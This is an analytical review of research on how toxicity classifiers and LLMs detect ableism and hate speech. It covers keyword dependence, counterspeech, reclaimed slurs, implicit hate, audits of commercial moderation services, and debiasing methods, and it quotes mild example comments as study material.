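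AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages overall, and 6.8% in the two datasets of implicit hate. On some datasets it missed 98% of the hate aimed at mentally disabled people. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had let through, it blocked every one. The messages were already hateful, so the slurs must have triggered the blocking.

By itself, that result would also fit a system with a very high threshold, since adding a slur makes a hateful message worse. But AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or empower people. Together, the two results show that AutoMod's decision depended heavily on the word and little on how it was used. The results cover hate against several groups, though, so they don't show how large the effect is for ableism alone. They also don't show that Perspective or Azure works the same way. Shukla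 and colleagues also suspect that Twitch removes some slurs before messages reach AutoMod.

### How disabled people judged the explanations

Phutane and colleagues asked another 40 disabled people to judge 100 of the LLMs' explanations, covering 25 comments. None of the four models was a clear favourite. Participants appreciated that the explanations identified common kinds of ableism, but found many explanations generic, clinical or condescending.

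Claude's explanation for "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind" cited "a fundamental misunderstanding of disability", which would fit almost any comment in the set. A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some sight, which Claude's explanation omitted. The comment contains no offensive word that could have prompted Claude's response. The explanation was weak because the model either lacked the relevant information about blindness or didn't use it.

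Some explanations also included invented context. Gemini's explanation of "Does your reproductive system work properly?" was that the question suggests disabled people can't have sex or children, and many participants rejected this reading.

Other objections concerned intent. Many of Llama's explanations began by calling a comment "not ableist, but potentially condescending" or possibly well-intentioned. One participant replied that a condescending comment is ableist even if the speaker didn't mean it to be. But disabled people's interpretations could also be more charitable than the models'. Gemini's explanation called "I pray that God takes away your wheelchair forever!" extremely malicious, while a participant thought people who say this may not realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently.

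### Newer models and Indian raters

All four LLMs in the study now have successors, and nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective test once Jigsaw closes the service. No independent team appears to have repeated any part of the study. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), by Phutane and Vashistha, two of the original researchers, is the closest to a repeat. It tested three newer models, Llama 3.1 and four models developed in India on 100 of the same comments, 85 ableist and 15 harmless. The raters were 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India.

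The second study used a scale from 0 to 10, so the first study's ableism ratings need converting before they can be compared:

| Rater | Ableist comments, first study | Ableist comments, second study | Harmless comments, first study | Harmless comments, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | 7.5 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemini Flash, then Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0 | 9.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
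| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.0 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 in both | 7.0 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Disabled Americans | 6.8 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Claude and Llama no longer overrated the harmless comments. The choice of comments or the new prompt must explain some of this change, because the same model, Llama 3.1, was in both studies and its rating fell about as much as Claude's. With only 15 harmless comments, leaving out a few difficult ones, such as the one about "m\*dget", could shift the average a lot.

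Gemini went from giving ableist comments the lowest ratings of the four to giving them the highest. This is hard to explain if it depends on slurs. If 65% of these comments were implicit, as in the full set, then even if every explicit comment scored 10, the implicit ones would average about 9.

Phutane and Vashistha conclude that Western models overrate ableist harm, and warn that this could lead to censorship of legitimate discussion about disability. The models did rate ableist comments higher than people did. But GPT-4o, Claude and Llama rated harmless comments lower than either group of human raters did, so the study gives little reason to expect those three models to flag many harmless comments.

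Indian raters scored the ableist comments slightly higher on average than American raters did (6.97 against 6.47), but they were much more tolerant of encouragement. They gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" 1.63, while Americans gave it 5.28. Indian participants often explained such ratings by citing the speaker's good intentions. But they gave "Are you sure your partner loves you?" 8.13 for ableism, describing the fear of being a burden. Americans gave it 0.67 and thought it was rude but could apply to anyone.

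The Western models rated some of these comments much as the Americans did. They gave "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" an average of 6.18, compared with 5.78 from Americans and 2.8 from Indians. Claude and GPT-4o called it "inspiration porn", a term disability activists use for treating disabled people as a source of inspiration for everyone else. The comment contains no insult, so the models seem to have learned an American view of ableism. Mentioning India in the prompt made no significant difference to most models' ratings.

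The four Indian models gave the ableist comments an average score of 6.1, compared with 8.6 from the Western models, and often explained the comments wrongly. For example, the Indian model Airavata interpreted "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?" as implying that disabled people can't succeed in life.

### The same comment in two kinds of Hindi

Phutane and Vashistha also translated the comments into casual and formal Hindi, which differ mainly in the word for "you" and the matching verb endings, so the two versions were close to minimal pairs. The versions of one comment, about loving yourself to heal your pain, differed by a verb ending, *kar* or *karein*. Llama's explanation described the casual version as "very hurtful and dismissive", but the formal version as general advice and only mildly ableist.

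The paper reports that LLMs in general rated casual Hindi as more harmful, but its test results are mixed. Llama and Claude rated it higher for both toxicity and ableism, Gemini rated it lower, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Indian participants rated the casual versions slightly less toxic, if anything, and some explained that casual language sounds like a friend talking. Small changes in wording clearly affected some of the models, but these were changes in tone, which people also notice and interpret differently.

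The Western models also rated comments as less toxic in Hindi than in English. Their average rating for "What is wrong with you?" fell from 8.32 to 3.17. The Hindi version is a question about the person's *pareshaani*, which means something like "trouble" or "worry", so it may simply be gentler. However, two other Hindi or Urdu speakers had checked that the translations carried the same weight.

### GPT-4o as an annotator

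In the study by Smith and colleagues, disabled people agreed with 72.3% of GPT-4o's judgments about ableism in short stories and with the same share of human judgments. When asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose GPT-4o, 23.4% chose the human version, and 32.7% had no preference.

Agreement with the finished annotations doesn't show how much the human annotators disagreed. Between 15 and 18 people with the relevant disability annotated each story, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.18 for the stories about reduced mobility and autism to 0.40 for the one about intellectual and learning disabilities. The human version included any phrase that at least two of them had flagged for a similar reason, a low threshold. GPT-4o also drafted the summaries of their explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited against the originals. Participants were therefore comparing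 GPT-4o's annotations with a combination of many people's judgments that GPT-4o had helped to write up, so it isn't surprising that they found GPT-4o's more consistent.

The choice of phrases to flag is most relevant to detection, and participants rated the human choices slightly higher than GPT-4o's in six of the seven stories. They rated GPT-4o's suggested corrections higher in six of the seven. The prompt asked GPT-4o for "every single phrase or concept" that was explicitly or subtly ableist, which implies that there is something to find. The researchers had earlier given GPT-4o material on avoiding ableism, but the results were inconsistent and overly critical.

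Some participants thought GPT-4o still went too far. One participant from the deaf community objected that removing a mention of deafness made the character's portrayal less nuanced. If GPT-4o often treated the name of a disability as part of the problem, that would resemble older classifiers' bias toward identity terms. However, a few complaints aren't enough to establish how often this happened.

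Wang and Song tested four recent models and found that none missed hateful statements about disabled people significantly more often than the same statements about other groups. Most of those statements are blunt attacks, however, so a model could catch them all and still miss a patronising compliment. *DisaBench* examined recent models' replies to questions about disability. Overt toxicity was rare, so a filter for offensive words would catch little. Stereotyping accounted for 42% of the replies that both annotators considered harmful.

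### What disabled users expect from filters

For *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 disabled social media users and then held focus groups where they showed them mock-ups of filters for ableism. Fourteen of the participants were content creators or influencers, so they had more experience of public abuse than most users.

The few who had used word filters described both kinds of error, blocking harmless comments and missing ableist ones. One had blocked the word "herbal" to stop people from advertising miracle cures under posts about chronic illness, but worried about losing genuine comments about herbal tea. Another found that a preset filter on Twitch removed words that weren't offensive. A third had to keep adding new variants of the same ableist phrases.

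Most participants doubted that AI would do much better. They expected it to take words out of context and hide historical discussion, quoted abuse, or reclaimed terms such as "cripple". One had friends who call themselves "hearing impaired", a phrase that many deaf people dislike, and feared that a filter would silence them. For people who know few other disabled people offline, a false alarm could mean missing a message from someone who shares their experience.

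Nobody in the study tried a working filter, so these are expectations, and some participants based theirs on bad experiences with platforms' existing moderation. The results from Twitch suggest they are reasonable for at least one widely used system, but they may be too pessimistic about newer LLMs, which correctly rated most of the small number of harmless comments in *Disability Across Cultures*.

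Most participants preferred choosing which types of ableism to filter over setting an overall level of intensity. One joked that "mildly ableist" was like "mildly punched". Many also preferred that comments be placed behind a click-through warning rather than removed, partly because someone could still be in danger from a death threat that the filter had hidden.

Many filters rank harms by severity, but this ranking didn't match participants' experience either. One participant told Heung and colleagues that patronising comments bothered him more than outright hate speech. He could simply block someone hateful, but felt he had to engage with a patronising person and teach them something.

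## Hate speech more widely: harmless uses flagged and harmful statements missed

Disabled users complained that filters block harmless comments and let ableist ones through. Researchers have found both errors in tests involving race, religion, gender and sexuality too. Some of these tests are much larger than the ones on ableism, and a few come closer to isolating the effect of a single word. But some of the tested systems handle quotations or polite hatred fairly well, which suggests that not every system just matches keywords. Many of the most detailed results are for models that their developers have since replaced.

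### Quotation and counterspeech

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell counterspeech from the hateful speech it answers. The study used pairs of texts, each with a hateful statement and an expert's reply. In one pair, the expert answers the claim that Jews are born greedy by tracing it to medieval stereotypes. A second collection paired misinformation, for example about COVID vaccines, with corrections. A statement and its reply typically shared three or four words in a row.

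A perfect system would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies. These are some of the results for hate speech:

| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The first system is a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset written largely by a language model. It flagged 24% of the replies and 22% of the hateful statements, so its flags didn't help tell them apart. The GPT models did much better. The percentages are consistent with a test of 90 replies, of which GPT-4 would have wrongly flagged eight and GPT-3.5 Turbo ten, a difference too small to show reliably which of the two is better.

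Gligorić and colleagues also asked the GPT models directly whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies, about twice as many as it flagged as hateful. So it often left a reply unflagged even when it had mistaken the mention for use. Still, the two errors tended to occur together. Across both topics, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies that it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that confusing use with mention leads to false alarms. That's plausible, but if a reply's disagreement is hard to spot, that could cause both errors without one causing the other.

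The false alarm rate also depended on which group the reply defended. For GPT-4, it was 12% for replies about Jews, 9% for people of color, 1% for women and zero for disabled people. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that the systems treat any mention of certain groups as impermissible. But if mentioning Jews were enough, GPT-4 would have flagged far more than 12% of those replies. The replies also repeat different claims about each group, and some of those claims may be nastier than others. Changing only the group named in each reply would show how much of the difference is due to the group rather than the claim.

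GPT-4 flagged replies containing quotation marks more often than the rest, at 29% compared with 7%. Those figures fit two replies out of seven and six out of 83, which is too few to conclude much.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10% of the corrections to misinformation. Words such as "vaccine" and "gene" were more common in the corrections it flagged, which suggests that it responded to keywords. "Fake" and "lying" were more common in the ones it passed, which suggests that it also responded to the writer's stance when the writer was blunt. These effects are hard to separate because the corrections about vaccines may also have been more polite, and "please" was among the words associated with false alarms.

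*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), a German study, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and German versions of Llama 2 on texts that people had collected because they were difficult for classifiers. All of the models misclassified the same 30 texts, whether the prompt included five examples or none. Many of these texts were counterspeech or reports of hate crimes. Because the dataset is deliberately difficult, the results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

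GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date. Wang and Song ran newer models on HateCheck, and these left most quotations of this kind unflagged, although the weakest model still flagged about one in six.

### Reclaimed words

Reclaimed words are a harder test, because the same sentence can be friendly or insulting depending on who says it. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a dataset that varies both the word and the speaker. They took 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and removed the slur from each to make a template. They then filled the gap with eight different words, including "queer", which many people now consider fully reclaimed, and others that are still taboo.

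Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results, with two annotators per text. They labelled each text once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and once assuming that the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if written by an insider and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which listed eleven kinds of harm but applied nine of them only to outsiders.

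The researchers tested Perspective, another toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and three LLMs: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Detoxify was at a disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen tweets that it scored as highly toxic. The LLMs received the annotators' definition of harm, but at first no information about the author. Scored against the labels for insiders, they did as follows:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
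|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A program that flagged every text would have a precision of about 0.155 and a recall of 1. GPT-3.5 was barely better than that.

A model can't be expected to know which set of labels to match without information about the author, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that an insider had written the post. Even then, none of the three models had an F1 above 0.39. This is stronger evidence of a fault in the models, because they had both the missing fact and a written rule for using it. The information did have some effect, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral raised fewer false alarms.

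Dorn and colleagues report the worst results for 464 texts whose wording shows that the author is an insider, as when a writer uses the slur and then adds "some of us are actually really dumb". Without information about the author, no model's F1 was above 0.15 on these texts. They conclude that the models fail to use such clues, but F1 is misleading here. The reported recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful, so even a model that flagged fairly few harmless texts would have low precision. The reported figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in this group, Llama 2 about 45% and Mistral 28%. Those are bad results, but they don't show that the clues had no effect. Testing that would require comparing each text with a version that leaves the clue out.

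The templates provide the best evidence about keywords because each one appears with several different slurs. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each LLM's scores but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The models therefore scored some slurs as worse than others, while the annotators' judgments depended almost entirely on the rest of the sentence and the assumed speaker. The choice of slur had less effect on the models' scores when the prompt contained more context. Since every text contains one of the eight words, the experiment can't measure how a slur changes the scores compared with a neutral word. Dorn and colleagues say they hope to rerun the templates with terms such as "gay".

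All five systems are old, and so is WildGuard, the 2024 model that flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's audit.

### Whether people agree that a word is reclaimed

A test of how well systems detect reclaimed words depends on its reference labels, which are less reliable than they look. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 19 teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in 4,983 social media posts. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the majority vote became the reference label. The organisers tried to balance the pool of labellers by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

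| Language | Posts | Labelled reclaimed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 |

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Agreement among the English annotators was close to chance. One post that the majority labelled as reclaimed is a joke by someone who says they use a certain anti-trans slur only when working on their cars, where it is short for "transmission". The writer is friendly towards trans people but isn't reclaiming the slur, so a system whose answer was marked wrong might have understood the post correctly.

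The higher agreement in Italian may be due to users' profile biographies, which the dataset includes for Italian and Spanish but not for English. The organisers say these biographies could help annotators judge whether the speaker had a claim to the word. But this explanation is uncertain, because the three languages also differ in their sources and annotators, and Spanish agreement was low even with biographies.

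A post labelled "not reclaimed" can still be harmless. In one Spanish example, a man complains that people in a passing Pride parade shouted a slur at him. He is reporting what they said, not reclaiming the slur or insulting anyone with it. A platform that blocked everything labelled "not reclaimed" would block his complaint.

Seventeen teams fine-tuned language models, and only four built their systems mainly around a generative LLM. Most teams also used features such as the post's sentiment, assuming that negative posts are more likely to use a slur as an insult. That will often be true, but angry or disappointed people reclaim slurs too. In an Italian post from the dataset, a disabled writer uses a slur for themselves and offers to buy the drinks on the day an LGBTQ+ event's manifesto opposes ableism as well as sexism and racism. The annotators correctly labelled this use as reclaimed,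 but the implied complaint could mislead a system that relied on sentiment.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* asks annotators to separate two kinds of reclamation, following the philosopher Robin Jeshion. In pride reclamation, people use a word to express pride in belonging to the group, and present it as an acceptable way for anyone to refer to them. In insular reclamation, members use the word with each other as a sign of camaraderie but don't accept it from outsiders. "Queer" is now mostly an example of pride reclamation. The distinction affects how much weight a classifier should give the speaker's identity. When a word is reclaimed only for use within the group, a classifier can't reliably tell whether a use is acceptable without information about the speaker.

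In *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alacam and colleagues studied HateWiC, a dataset for judging whether a particular word is hateful in a particular sentence. They criticise earlier work for concentrating on differences between annotators and often overlooking the linguistic context, which can also change how different readers react to a word.

### Harm without hostile words

If classifiers depend on keywords, they are also likely to miss hateful statements that contain none. Implicit hate takes several forms, all of which require the reader to infer part of the meaning. The examples below are made up and fairly mild.

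| Form | Example | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "We need someone good at maths. Ask one of the Asian students." | That the compliment treats everyone in a group as alike |
| Insinuation | "Funny how tools only started disappearing when that family moved in." | That the speaker is accusing the family of theft, and perhaps why |
| Sarcasm | "A woman driver, wonderful. I'll cancel my plans for the evening." | That the speaker means the opposite of "wonderful" |
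| Coded term | "Ask yourself who owns the newspapers. The globalists, of course." | That some speakers use "globalists" to mean Jews |

The first and third examples name a group, unlike the second, so a model that treats identity terms as suspicious might flag them, though for a poor reason. The word in the fourth has many harmless uses, and a filter that blocked it would also block many posts about trade policy.

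*Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) describes a post that classifiers missed: "now they just need to feed themselves, educate themselves". In the original thread, "they" meant people of African origin. As the paper points out, the same sentence could be harmless in another conversation, so a classifier that saw only the sentence could not reliably classify it. Even a model that paid no special attention to slurs would have made this error, because the context was missing.

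In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues published *Latent Hatred*, a dataset that sorts implicit hate into types such as irony and stereotypes. ToxiGen followed in 2022. It includes the claim that people's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but contains no slur and doesn't name a race. Because a language model generated most of the sentences, the dataset could be large and avoid obvious words. However, the sentences may not resemble what people post, and some of the labels are doubtful.

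More recent studies disagree about how well LLMs do. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) concludes that existing moderators, including proprietary ones, have limited ability to detect nuanced hate speech and implicit bias. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit* (2025) reports that LLMs have had mixed results as direct replacements for classifiers. It instead uses an LLM to supply background information about a post and a conventional classifier to label the post.

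Other evidence favours the LLMs. Schmid, von Däniken and colleagues (2025) collected German comments from X together with the post that started each conversation and the earlier replies, focusing on comments that are hard to recognise as hateful in isolation. With the conversation in the prompt, LLMs could identify such comments even when they contained no explicitly hateful language. A model that only matched keywords in the comment could not have done this, although the surrounding posts might have contained keywords of their own.

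Models also make the opposite error. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a paper on moderating Korean hate speech, cites *Don't Go to Extremes*, which reports "excessive sensitivity" in LLMs asked to detect implicit hate. A model could flag too many texts that contain no slurs because it relies on the names of groups, or because its prompt or training makes it look for offence everywhere. Reliance on slurs wouldn't cause this error.

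### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, measures both false alarms and misses in five commercial products: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective. The researchers sent them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They ran the main tests twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

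They used four datasets. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains real posts, focus on implicit hate. HateXplain has short, mostly explicit posts, and Civil Comments has longer comments, averaging 48 words. About half of the texts in each dataset were hateful. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts it missed.

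| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 44 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| Google | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 77 / 4 | 58 / 2 |
| Microsoft | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 61 / 10 | 20 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 41 / 9 | 17 / 26 |
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 42 / 21 | 3 / 21 |

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in the two datasets of implicit hate than in the two datasets of explicit hate. False alarm rates were highest on HateXplain, where even the best service flagged 41% of the harmless posts. This is roughly what we would expect if the services relied on keywords.

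One of the paper's figures for OpenAI on ToxiGen looks wrong. With half of the texts hateful, 6% false alarms and 33% misses would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. That accuracy would mean OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts, slightly more than Amazon did.

The rates for Civil Comments also look better than they would be in practice, because hate is much rarer on most platforms than in that dataset. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are hateful. Given its error rates, Amazon's service would catch about 92 and wrongly flag about 740 harmless comments, so roughly eight of every nine flags would be false alarms.

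### Low thresholds and high thresholds

Both kinds of error depend on the score at which a service flags a text. Perspective's error rates of 1% and 75% on ToxiGen could mean that it can't tell implicit hate from harmless text, or that it scores implicit hate higher but not high enough to flag it. To find out which, Hartmann and colleagues also calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and would be 50% if the service were guessing.

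Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, so its scores contained a good deal of information that the threshold discarded. Its AUC was only 70% on HateXplain, where the hate is more explicit, and OpenAI's was 87% on both datasets. The two services therefore ranked the implicit hate in ToxiGen at least as well as the explicit hate in HateXplain, which we wouldn't expect from keyword dependence alone. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the implicit hate.

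This result deserves some caution, because machine-written sentences may contain regularities that help a classifier, and the figures were lower on SBIC's real posts, at 74% for Perspective and 81% for OpenAI. Google's service had an AUC between 52% and 67% on the four datasets, so no choice of threshold would have made it work well.

### Which groups, and which words

Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Its false alarm rate on ToxiGen reached 99% for sentences about Jewish people and for those about disabled people.

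Results for disability varied widely between services. Hartmann and colleagues report that most services often missed hate against disabled people in ToxiGen and SBIC. But on a version of the AUC that focuses on one group at a time, OpenAI's service scored 93% for disability in ToxiGen, its best result for any of the eight groups, while Google's scored 41%, which is worse than guessing. A platform's choice of supplier could therefore determine whether its filter misses ableist hate or blocks nearly everything that disabled people write about themselves.

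To test whether group names affected the scores, the researchers compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named. Terms for minorities generally scored higher than terms for the corresponding majority, but the size of the effect varied by term. "Gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than terms for white people. Jewish and Muslim terms raised the scores from Amazon's service the most, but only in harmless sentences. In hateful sentences, the rest of the text had probably pushed the score so high that the name could add little.

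The pairs contain almost nothing about disability, because the ready-made templates had no usable disability terms and too few of the real posts contained any. The audit therefore can't show whether a word like "disabled" caused Google's false alarms.

Two of the researchers sorted a sample of about 2,000 errors by type. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms, and reclaimed words up to 10%. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses. Another 8% to 15% of the misses referred to the target by a name, sometimes a slur, that the service apparently didn't recognise.

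While sorting the errors, the researchers also disagreed with the dataset's label, or were unsure about it, for 11% to 24% of the false alarms and 19% to 30% of the misses, depending on the service. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table, at least on ToxiGen and HateXplain, the two datasets they sampled.

These figures are from 2024, and the companies can change their services without notice. The audit is still the fullest comparison of its kind, but a buyer would need to repeat the tests before relying on it to choose a supplier.

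### Seven moderators and the same sentence

The five services often disagreed about the same dataset, and Fasching and Lelkes measured this kind of disagreement more directly. They gave the same sentences to OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large). They gave the LLMs no definition or examples of hate speech because they wanted to see what standards the models already had. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

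For 958,500 hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap between systems depended on the target. For example, hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 from Mistral's service and 0.42 from OpenAI's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. The systems nearly agreed on hateful sentences containing any of three notorious slurs, for which the standard deviation was between 0.09 and 0.12.

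Differences in scores exaggerate the disagreement, though, because a 0.6 from one company doesn't mean the same as a 0.6 from another. Fasching and Lelkes found that OpenAI's service flags a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.81 from OpenAI's service and 0.97 from Mistral's, so both would have flagged a typical one. The services do disagree about the sentences on "woke people", since Mistral's would flag nearly all of them, while OpenAI's average was right at its threshold. The share of sentences that the systems gave different yes-or-no labels would measure disagreement better than the gap between their average scores.

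The systems disagreed more sharply on the positive sentences. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's service averaged 0.96 and GPT-4o exactly zero. For praise of Ku Klux Klan members, Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 and OpenAI's 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's scores as false alarms. They conclude that its service relies mainly on the group's name, while OpenAI's gives more weight to the sentence's sentiment.

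Many people would agree with Mistral, since calling Klansmen great people endorses what the Klan does. The sentence contains no slur, but its meaning is a good reason to flag it. However, a model could flag it merely because it had learned to associate "KKK" with hate. Fasching and Lelkes also tested neutral sentences about the same groups. If Mistral's service scored neutral statements about Klan members just as high, the name would be the more likely cause.

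## Ways to reduce keyword dependence, and how far they work

Developers can address keyword dependence when they train a model, choose what information it receives, write its instructions, or decide what happens to the posts it flags. These remedies suit different causes. Better training data can weaken the link between "aspie" and insults, but the model will still lack information about who is speaking, and that information helps only if the model uses it.

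### Changing the training

The oldest remedy is to balance the data, so that a group's name is no more common in harmful posts than in harmless ones. Take the invented dataset in which a word appeared in 200 of 10,000 posts. Of those 200 posts, 120 were toxic, compared with 10% of all posts. To remove the association, a developer would have to add about 1,136 harmless posts containing the word:

120 / (200 + 1,136) ≈ 1,000 / (10,000 + 1,136) ≈ 0.09

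The word's PMI is then zero, and so is its weight in a model whose only input is whether the word is present. But this takes nearly six times as many posts as originally contained the word, and the developer has to repeat this for every other affected word.

The added text also has to resemble the text the model will classify in use. When Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages, about 70% of the disparity between identity terms remained, possibly because a network can learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedia prose without much change in how it scores comments containing the word.

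A second approach removes examples instead of adding them. An algorithm called AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, tests each one on the rest, and discards the examples that they nearly always get right. If the word "aspie" is enough to classify "he's just an aspie" correctly, AFLite discards that post, and the final model has to learn from posts where the word alone isn't enough.

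A third approach penalises the model for relying on group names. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = L_task + α × Σ φ(w)²

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The sum covers the words in a post that are on a list of group names, φ(w) is how far the word w moves the model's score, and α sets the weight of this extra penalty. The method estimates φ(w) by hiding the word and recording the change in the score, then repeating this with different neighbouring words supplied by a language model. Suppose "gay" moves the score by 0.6 and α is 0.1. The extra penalty is 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036. If training reduces the word's effect to 0.1, the extra penalty falls to 0.001.

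A model can't ignore group names altogether, because "I hate immigrants" and "I hate Mondays" differ only in what the speaker hates. Since φ(w) averages over many possible neighbours, the model can in principle still use the name in combination with particular phrases. Kennedy and colleagues found that the penalty reduced false alarms on *New York Times* sentences that mention these groups, while the model performed as well or better on the forum posts it was built for. Journalism is an easy test, though, because it contains few reclaimed slurs and few angry replies to insults.

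In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the debiasing methods they tested had only a limited ability to prevent biased behaviour related to swear words, slurs, identity terms and markers of African American English. They tested data filtering, including AFLite, and a method that trains a model alongside a deliberately biased one, so that the biased model learns the shortcuts.

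Zhou and colleagues attributed some of the bias to the labels. If annotators marked harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, a model trained on those labels learns to do the same. Filtering could make this worse, because AFLite keeps posts whose labels a simple classifier fails to predict, and such a classifier often fails on mislabelled posts. Correcting the labels worked better. They had GPT-3 rewrite the dialect tweets in more standard English and used the rewrites to revise the original labels. This weakened the association between dialect and toxicity, even though the new labels were synthetic.

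Later work improved parts of this approach but did not solve the problem. The penalty in the formula needs a list of words, so if a developer forgets to include "deaf", the penalty does not reduce that word's effect. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) removed the need for a list by training the network not to concentrate its attention on a few words. Their method matched or beat earlier ones on three datasets in English and Italian.

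Training on minimal pairs means having people edit a hateful post just enough to make it harmless, then training on both versions. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found that models trained this way raised more false alarms on harmless uses of identity terms than models trained on the original posts. If the edits always change the hostile word or the group's name, the model learns that those words decide the label. Including other kinds of edits reduced the problem.

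These methods all aim mainly to reduce false alarms. "You're so brave for living with a disability" contains no slur to rebalance, and penalising the weight on "disability" might make a model even less likely to flag the sentence. The large improvement on HateCheck between 2020 and 2026 also coincided with a switch to general language models, whose performance probably owes more to their size and broad training than to any of these techniques.

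### Adding the thread, the community or the speaker

The comment "He's wrong." doesn't show who is wrong about what, so one remedy is to give the model the rest of the conversation. Schmid and colleagues found that LLMs could use the conversation to recognise harmful German comments that looked harmless alone. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving earlier classifiers the previous comment and found no evidence that any of them helped. One likely reason is that context rarely changed their annotators' labels, so a classifier could do almost as well in training without using it. A prompted LLM doesn't need thousands of labelled threads to learn to use context, because it has already learned to follow conversations from other training data.

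The community where a post appears is a cruder signal, but it is easy to obtain. In the earlier example, the same word was far more likely to be harmful on a gaming site than on a support forum, and a model that takes the community as an input can treat the two cases differently. Such a model will do badly when hostile outsiders flood the support forum, because it has learned to flag fewer posts there.

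A further step is to tell the model who is speaking. In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of about 33,000 potentially offensive statements, each paired with a situation, a speaker and a listener. For example, "your English is very good" may be an insult when a white man says it to a non-white colleague, but a sincere compliment when a language teacher says it to a student. They trained models, some with this context and some without, to explain the speaker's intent, the listener's likely reaction and the harm. The models without context gave significantly worse explanations, and their accuracy was 29% lower where the context reversed whether a statement was offensive.

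That is good evidence that such models can use context when it is relevant and explicit. It is weaker evidence about real posts, because real users seldom state who they are and because a language model generated the contexts and explanations in the dataset. A model trained on them may partly be learning assumptions built into the language model about how white men and language teachers talk.

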